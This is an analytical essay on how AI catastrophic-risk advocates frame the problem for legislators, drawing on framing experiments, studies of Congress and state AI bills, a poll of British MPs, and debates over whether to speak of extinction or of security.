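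The gains are relative to the control group's rate, which appears in neither the paper's abstract nor the pair's summary for general readers. It was probably low, as it is for most unsolicited email. When members of the same team invited the legislators to take a survey that December, only about 2% did, though a survey takes more effort than a click. If 3% of the roughly 2,430 offices in the control group engaged, or 73 offices, a 34% gain would bring that to 98, about one more office in every hundred. With a base rate of 10%, about three more in every hundred would have engaged.

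Clicks are also weak evidence of how a policymaker would vote, since an aide may have clicked out of curiosity or even hostility. The control email had little to click on except the think tank's website, so some of the gain may come simply from offering people something to read. The comparison between the ethics and competition emails doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that advocates can get attention with either framing, at least on a subject most offices knew little about. But no version of the email mentioned extinction or loss of control.

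Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law. The second result fits Guber and Bosso's view that framing works best on unfamiliar issues, although here substantive emails did better whichever frame they used. If unfamiliarity explains the result, the same emails might do less well now that most states have debated AI.

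Stories seem to help on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use. The recipients were policymakers the researchers had already identified as champions of the issue, so the trials show little about persuading anyone new.

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussions affect the positions legislators take on policy proposals. A similar experiment could brief some legislators on "loss of control" and others on "AI security", then compare how many in each group sponsor a bill.

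### Who leads Congress

Advocates often assume that the public has to adopt a name before politicians will. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested a version of this using 4.9 million #AI tweets from 2017 to 2019, along with tweets about AI by members of Congress and articles in the *New York Times*. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and international competition.

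When the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, Congress as a whole posted about one and a half more tweets about AI that week, or 22% more than usual. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, though the last two increases could be due to chance. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but had no special influence on ethics.

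The conclusion about ethics is weakly supported. An estimate of 13% isn't far below 20%, and members of Congress posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so a real influence could easily have gone undetected. Schiff also warns against treating the results as causal, since a news story could prompt both groups to tweet in the same week. The people who used #AI in 2017 were also not typical voters.

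In the same data, the share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics grew from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share grew only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject mostly from sources other than the public, perhaps academics, campaigners or journalists. So a new way of describing AI can spread among politicians without first becoming popular with the public.

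A new name for a problem can also spread without changing policy much. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Officials often mentioned ethics, but most of the measures they proposed were usual for a new technology, such as research funding, access to data and training for engineers. Privacy and transparency fared better than inequality or human rights. Schiff suggests this was because privacy and transparency seemed to have technical fixes, and officials could justify them as ways to make consumers trust AI and buy more of it.

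He also suggests that agencies interpreted broad ethical statements through their existing habits and instruments. This interpretation is the third step in the route from name to remedy that Baumgartner and Jones's work implies. A government could treat "existential risk" the same way, using the phrase in every strategy it publishes while funding the same programmes as before.

### How AI bills become partisan

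*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation. The response rate was 2%, so the sample probably overrepresents legislators who already cared about AI.

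The debates show more clearly where the parties divided:

| Law | Problem that supporters stressed | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software for decisions before trial | Bias, then transparency | Public access to documents about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021, the same subject | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
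| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | A pause on purchases and interim rules | Some Republicans in favour |

Supporters of an Idaho bill changed their description of the problem before it passed, as Virginia's legislators did with flooding. The bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first said the software could be racially biased, and the bill would have required proof that it wasn't. After a Republican opponent disputed the bias, the bill's sponsor, also a Republican, said his main concern was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement for proof, kept public access to information about how the software works, and passed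 the bill without opposition.

Idaho's renaming coincided with the loss of a requirement that tools be proven free of bias, whereas Virginia's had removed no remedy. A defendant in Idaho could now inspect the documents behind a biased tool, but the state could keep using it. It isn't clear that the new description caused this change. Legislators also doubted that anyone could prove a tool free of bias, so the requirement might have failed whatever the bill's supporters had said.

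The bill's supporters also had their own interests. One of its strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business if courts used such software instead of cash bail. Its director urged legislators to require transparency whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. A representative of Idaho's defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", which is close to how the garbage can model describes policymaking.

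Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means steering a new issue towards the established policy field where the politics favour you most. They find that both parties could support laws against a new problem, such as software nobody can inspect, but split once speakers tied AI to an old dispute such as racial justice. The choice of witnesses may also have mattered. Insurers and business groups clashed with civil rights and consumer groups over Colorado's insurance bill, with no academics present. A year later, six academics testified on facial recognition, all in favour of restrictions.

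The few cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the description. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so their evidence would not include descriptions that caused a bill to fail. If they are right, though, loss of control might start with an advantage, because neither party has adopted it as its own issue. That advantage would shrink as soon as one did.

### What British MPs think would persuade MPs

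A more recent survey of national legislators comes from a consultancy. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) includes a poll of 102 British MPs, which the polling firm Yonder carried out in the first quarter of 2026. It asked which argument against greater use of AI would be most persuasive to MPs:

| Argument | MPs choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI helps fraudsters, abusers and hostile states | 31% |
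| AI is outrunning regulation and may do irreversible harm that nobody can predict | 29% |
| Many middle-income jobs will go | 17% |
| Creative workers will lose their living | 10% |
| AI uses too much electricity and other resources | 8% |
| AI brings surveillance and bias | 5% |

The second argument, the closest to loss of control, did about as well as the one about fraud and much better than extinction did in message tests with the public. But "irreversible harm" is milder than extinction, and the argument also includes a complaint about slow regulation, which may be the part that MPs recognised.

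The MPs were guessing what would persuade their colleagues, and their guesses may reflect their own opinions or speeches they had recently heard. The sample is also small. Labour MPs mentioned jobs more often than Conservatives did (20% against 5%), but the poll included only 21 Conservatives, so 5% is one person. The question was about using AI less, so an MP who chose "irreversible harm" would not necessarily want a law requiring tests.

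Teneo sells companies advice on how to make their case, so it has a commercial interest in its report's conclusion that technology firms misjudge what politicians care about. Its interpretation therefore calls for more caution than its percentages. One of the reassurances Teneo offered MPs was that the "AI Safety Institute" tests advanced models, although ministers had renamed the institute a year earlier. Only 10% thought this would reassure MPs most.

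### Three ways to start the conversation

Advocates have to meet ministers before better studies are available, and those who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about what to tell them.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on superintelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president, want advocates to speak plainly about extinction and loss of control. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes a similar case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The argument is that officials are unlikely to reduce a risk that nobody names to them, and that they will drop a recommendation they don't understand once it becomes inconvenient. And if the people who take extinction seriously avoid the word, the idea will keep sounding like science fiction.

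The essay gives an example of the opposite approach, a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. About ten organisations drafted it, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. They worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own version. Its staff also searched 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The last two counts understate concern about loss of control, because about 7% of the submissions raised something like it in other words.

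Other advocates would start with harms that legislators already deal with, such as fraud or danger to children. A committee on child protection has staff, witnesses and legal powers, and its members' constituents will welcome a new law. The members can act this year without accepting anyone's forecast. They also learn how AI companies work and get to know an adviser they may trust on harder subjects later. CeSIA's director accepts that this could turn out to be the best strategy, but the essay also gives a discouraging example. At a recent G7 meeting, governments gave priority to child safety among the risks of AI, and the ministerial declaration did not include loss of control.

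A third group prefers the language of national security. Security officials are used to planning for disasters that may never happen, and both parties fund their work. An engineered disease or an attack on the power grid is also easy to understand. That G7 declaration did include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and British ministers kept loss of control in their institute's remit by treating it as a security risk.

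It is difficult to move policymakers from security risks to loss of control. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, CeSIA's director found ministerial advisers more willing to discuss cyber risks, but they went no further, and some suspected hype. Security language also suggests a remedy that many of these advocates dread. If the danger is a rival with powerful AI, the obvious response is to build more powerful AI first.

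The three groups overlap more than one would expect from their arguments. The statement that ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to support mentions extinction, but also says superintelligence would compromise national and global security. CeSIA's director recommends writing different scenarios for security officials, trade unionists and people worried about European competitiveness, and sees nothing wrong with leaving out the bluntest language in some first meetings. Their real disagreement is over whether an advocate can leave extinction out altogether.

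### What the briefings achieved

ControlAI says it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed its campaign. In Canada, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, one ControlAI employee, Samuel Buteau, brought together MPs from several parties who signed the group's statement, and this triggered a series of parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence.

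Public signatures and hearings show that some legislators will endorse a plain warning, which counts against the fear that such language always shuts down discussion. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require tests of advanced AI for loss of control.

The effect of the briefings themselves is much harder to measure. Suppose a campaign asks 600 legislators for a meeting, 120 agree and 40 of those sign a statement. The campaign can truthfully report that one in three of the legislators it met signed, but only one in 15 of those it asked did, and those who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic to begin with. If 30 of the 40 would have signed after a letter from a constituent, the meetings added only ten signatures. The campaign also can't know how many would have signed after a briefing about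 fraud or national security instead.

Advocates have more reason to report successes than to report legislators who dismissed them, partly because donors read these accounts. A backbench MP risks very little by signing, and hearings on superintelligence might have happened anyway in a year when AI agents were breaking into companies. CeSIA's director acknowledges a conflict of interest and tells readers to discount the essay accordingly.

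Some of the essay's figures also need checking. It reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. If "a handful" means five, the number has doubled three times in more than three years, or roughly once a year. The faster rate can therefore describe only part of that period, if it is right at all.

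A campaign could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. It would list legislators who had agreed to a meeting and randomly assign each to hear first about extinction, child safety or national security. Six months later, someone outside the campaign would count how many in each group had sponsored or publicly supported the same bill. With 100 legislators in each group, the study would probably detect a difference if 15% of one group and 30% of another had backed the bill. It might miss a smaller difference, but that would matter less to the campaign.

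### Whether anyone has heard the argument

CeSIA's director thinks the main problem is that nobody has presented the argument about catastrophic risk to most policymakers, so they haven't rejected it. In an essay, the director estimates that this is true of a majority of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers. At least a third of the policymakers the director has met in international forums did not know that serious people were worried. If the director is right, advocates would achieve more by holding more meetings than by refining their wording.

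These estimates come from one person's experience, but lobbying records are consistent with them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In the email experiment, the best content raised engagement by a third. By comparison, an advocate who had been writing to half the offices could roughly double the response by writing to the rest.

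The essay also argues that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. It cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 of a standard deviation. This advice is hard to follow when advocates disagree about the name, because an official who hears about "extinction" from one visitor, "AI security" from another and "frontier risk" from a third may not realise that all three came about the same problem.

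The analyst Dean Ball's account of the summit in Delhi suggests that wording still matters. He reported that many people in global policy circles had heard of AGI and chosen to dismiss it. They regarded it as an American imperialist idea and thought slightly less of anyone who used the term. More meetings with the same vocabulary would do little to persuade them, though Ball did change some minds in Delhi with the help of a report. CeSIA's director thinks advocates with no ties to American companies would have a better chance.

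*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians when they set their agendas, but most of all to politically engaged partisans in their own states. An advocate who has persuaded a legislator in private may therefore still need some of those partisans to raise the subject.

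### Names chosen for effect

Adapting a problem's name to an audience can be dishonest, even if it works. Suppose an adviser who mainly fears loss of control tells a senator that a bill on AI testing is about protecting teenagers. The bill would protect teenagers, so what he tells her is true. During negotiations she gives up the tests for autonomous agents in return for stricter age checks, believing she has kept the important part. Later she reads an article in which he says those agents could end civilisation. She now has reason to doubt what he tells her next, and perhaps what other people who warn about AI tell her.

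Defenders of adapted names can answer that everyone chooses which reasons to give. No adviser has time to give every reason for a bill, and a doctor who campaigns for clean energy may talk about asthma without hiding anything. This is a good answer if the adviser cares about teenagers and would support the bill for their sake alone, but not if they are a pretext. One way to tell is to ask whether he would mind the senator reading his private notes before she votes.

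Security language can mislead more seriously. If an adviser believes that nobody could control a superintelligent system, whether American or Chinese, but talks to a senator only about China, he misleads her about the remedy as well as his motives, and she may vote to speed up the research he wants to stop.

Advocates who speak plainly about AI risk can also lose trust. The word "extinction" may sound like a firm forecast, although most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it unlikely. A campaigner who tells legislators that the danger is two years away may lose credibility with them if it hasn't arrived by the third year. CeSIA's director wants advocates to publish specific predictions in advance so that they get credit when they are right, but sceptics could use the same predictions to show how often they were wrong.

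The adviser can use the familiar harm honestly by telling the senator at the start that loss of control worries him most, then spending the rest of the half-hour on teenagers. She may think him eccentric, and the meeting may end early. But if she supports the bill, she will know what the tests are for when someone offers her a concession in return for dropping them.
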